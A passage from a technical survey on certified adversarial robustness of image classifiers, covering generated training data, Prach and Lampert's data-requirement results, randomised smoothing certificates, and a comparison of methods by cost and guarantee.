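Gains were smaller on ImageNet, which already has more than a million real images. Adding two million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%.

Some of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from data outside CIFAR-10. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, the LiResNet team filtered its generated images with a model trained on 940 million images. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. Their images came from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and they picked subsets at random instead of filtering them. Generated images made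 up 70% of the training images in each pass.

They tested four designs, two with Euclidean guarantees and two with maximum-norm guarantees. Each row compares networks of the same size, trained for the same number of passes over the training data.

| Network | Norm and radius | Certified, real images only | Certified, with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large | Euclidean, 36/255 | 64.4% | 69.1% |
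| GloRo, large | Euclidean, 36/255 | 65.2% | 68.1% |
| SortNet, no dropout | Maximum, 8/255 | 36.5% | 41.8% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | Maximum, 8/255 | 34.0% | 37.5% |

SortNet has a proven accuracy of 41.8%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 73.71% under AutoAttack at the same norm and radius. This 32-point gap shows how far proven accuracy falls below accuracy measured under attack in the maximum norm.

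The SortNet row somewhat overstates the benefit of the generated images, because SortNet needs dropout when it is trained only on real images. With dropout, it reached up to 39.7% certified accuracy without any generated images. Once Altstidl and colleagues added them, SortNet did slightly better without dropout, which suggests that the images prevent overfitting, as dropout does. Across the four designs, certified accuracy rose most where the gap between training and test accuracy shrank most.

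Longer training helped mainly when generated images were added to the real ones. Tripling the number of passes raised the large GloRo network's certified accuracy by 0.1 points when it was trained on real images alone and by 1.1 points when generated images were included. Altstidl and colleagues tried up to 10 million generated images and found little improvement past 1 million, whatever the size of the network.

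Extra images don't help every certified method. In the same study, a method that tracks the range of values each neuron can take got much worse when trained on them.

### Why robust classifiers need so much data

Prach and Lampert explain in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* how an accurate classifier can be easy to learn while a robust one is practically impossible. They construct a family of problems for any number n of training examples. For n = 50,000 it works like this:

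1. Each input has 23 entries. The first 22 are −1 or +1 at random, which allows about 4.2 million combinations.
2. A rule φ, itself chosen at random, assigns a label of −1 or +1 to every combination.
3. The last entry is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

The sign of the last entry always gives the right label, so an accurate classifier is trivial to build. There is also a robust classifier, which rounds the first 22 entries to −1 or +1 and then applies φ. No change smaller than 1 can make it give the wrong label.

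But an attack of size δ can set the last entry to zero, and then the label can be predicted only from φ. The training set gives the value of φ for at most 1.2% of the combinations. On the rest, any classifier is right half the time, so the expected accuracy under attack is below 51% for every training method.

The rule φ is as hard to learn as a rule can be, and nothing suggests that classifying photographs is this hard. Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version of the problem in CIFAR-10. They used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a sum of 3,072 fixed patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Then they trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on images rebuilt from only some of the patterns.

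| Patterns kept | Share of variance | Accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The faint patterns in the third row correspond to the last entry in the theorem. They account for 2% of the variance and are enough for 85% accuracy, but a small change to the image can erase them. The 16 strongest patterns are hard to erase but generalise badly.

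Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. More computation without more data helped much less. Given long enough training, fully connected networks did about as well as convolutional ones, which is far from true in ordinary image classification.

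A gain of 5 points per doubling of the training data cannot last. Adding 4 million images to 50,000 is more than six doublings, which at that rate would have taken BRONet past 100%, but it gained only 7.7 points. Prach and Lampert tested up to 1 million generated images and found that gains shrank when the network stayed the same size. They suspect that generated images also help less than real ones.

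Architecture did not limit the performance of the networks trained on 50,000 images. A fully connected 1-Lipschitz network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images, even at a radius of 1. Changing only the loss function took one convolutional design from 93.2% accuracy with no certified predictions to 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified.

Lai and colleagues argued, by contrast, that 1-Lipschitz networks lack the capacity for large margins on every image. The two findings can both hold if the main limit is data when training on 50,000 images and capacity when training on millions. That would explain why using the largest LipNeXt helped only when generated images were added to the training data.

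Simply adding more training images won't close the gap. A nearest-neighbour classifier is robust when every new image is close to a training image of its own class. Prach and Lampert estimate, from how these distances shrink as the dataset grows, that it would take at least 10³¹ images to bring the typical distance down to about 1.

### Randomised smoothing

Training on noise gives no guarantee. *Randomised smoothing* obtains one by adding noise at prediction time as well. It starts from any classifier and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that comes up most often. If the two most frequent classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change to the input smaller than

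(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

in Euclidean length can alter the prediction. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The formula is also a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Let p be the probability of a class at input x, and let s = Φ⁻¹(p) be its score.

1. Of all classifiers that give the class probability p at x, the one whose probability falls fastest as x moves has a flat boundary, with the class on one side of it. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.
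2. If x lies a distance a inside that boundary, then p = Φ(a/σ), so s = a/σ.
3. Moving x a distance d straight towards the boundary reduces s to (a − d)/σ, a loss of d/σ.

Each smoothed score is 1/σ-Lipschitz, so moving the input a distance d changes it by at most d/σ. The leading score may fall by d/σ while the runner-up rises by the same amount, so setting 2d/σ equal to the initial gap between them gives the radius within which the prediction cannot change. This bound holds however steep the original classifier's scores are.

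With σ = 1/8 and only two classes receiving votes, certifying the usual radius of 0.14 requires the top class to get about 87% of them. More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The original classifier has to handle noisy images, so developers usually train it with noise augmentation. Another option is to remove the noise first. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Free* does this by putting a diffusion model in front of a standard classifier, and reports much better certified results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 than earlier work with custom denoisers.

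Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a real network, so a program has to estimate it by classifying noisy copies of the input. If all of 1,000 copies get the same class, one can be 99.9% confident only that p₁ is at least 0.9931, since 0.9931¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.001. That caps the radius at 2.46σ. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the work and raises the cap by 55%, to 3.81σ.

Hu and colleagues report that the method usually needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. They consider even an error rate below 0.1% unacceptable where a guarantee must be absolute. A certificate from a Lipschitz constant has no such error rate in theory, but faulty software can still make it wrong, as with the certifier that Tobler and colleagues examined.

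### Costs, guarantees and coverage

Brau and colleagues point out that a network trained with aggressive augmentation may be hard to fool without there being any way to prove it. A proof requires limiting the Lipschitz constant, smoothing the classifier or running a verifier. Augmentation should come first when the concern is blur or bad lighting, because these changes are far larger than any certified radius reported here. Generated images are worth adding to the training data of a 1-Lipschitz network whenever a good generator is available.

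| Method | Extra cost | Guarantee | Changes covered | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in training | More images per pass | None | Random noise of similar size | Up 0.4 points on both of Casadio and colleagues' datasets |
| Shifts, flips, blur | More images per pass | None | The transformations in the training set | Usually higher |
| Generated images | Making millions of images, longer training | None alone | Whatever the training method covers | Up 5.6 points for BRONet |
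| Lipschitz penalty | Extra network runs or norm estimates in training | Only with a valid upper bound on L | Small changes in a stated norm | Down 1.6 points on clothing, up 0.7 on traffic signs |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Slower training, one run per prediction | Certain, if the arithmetic and code are sound | Every change within the certified radius | Usually lower; up to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 with generated images |
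| Randomised smoothing | Thousands of runs per prediction | Holds with a stated probability | Every Euclidean change within the certified radius | Falls as σ grows |
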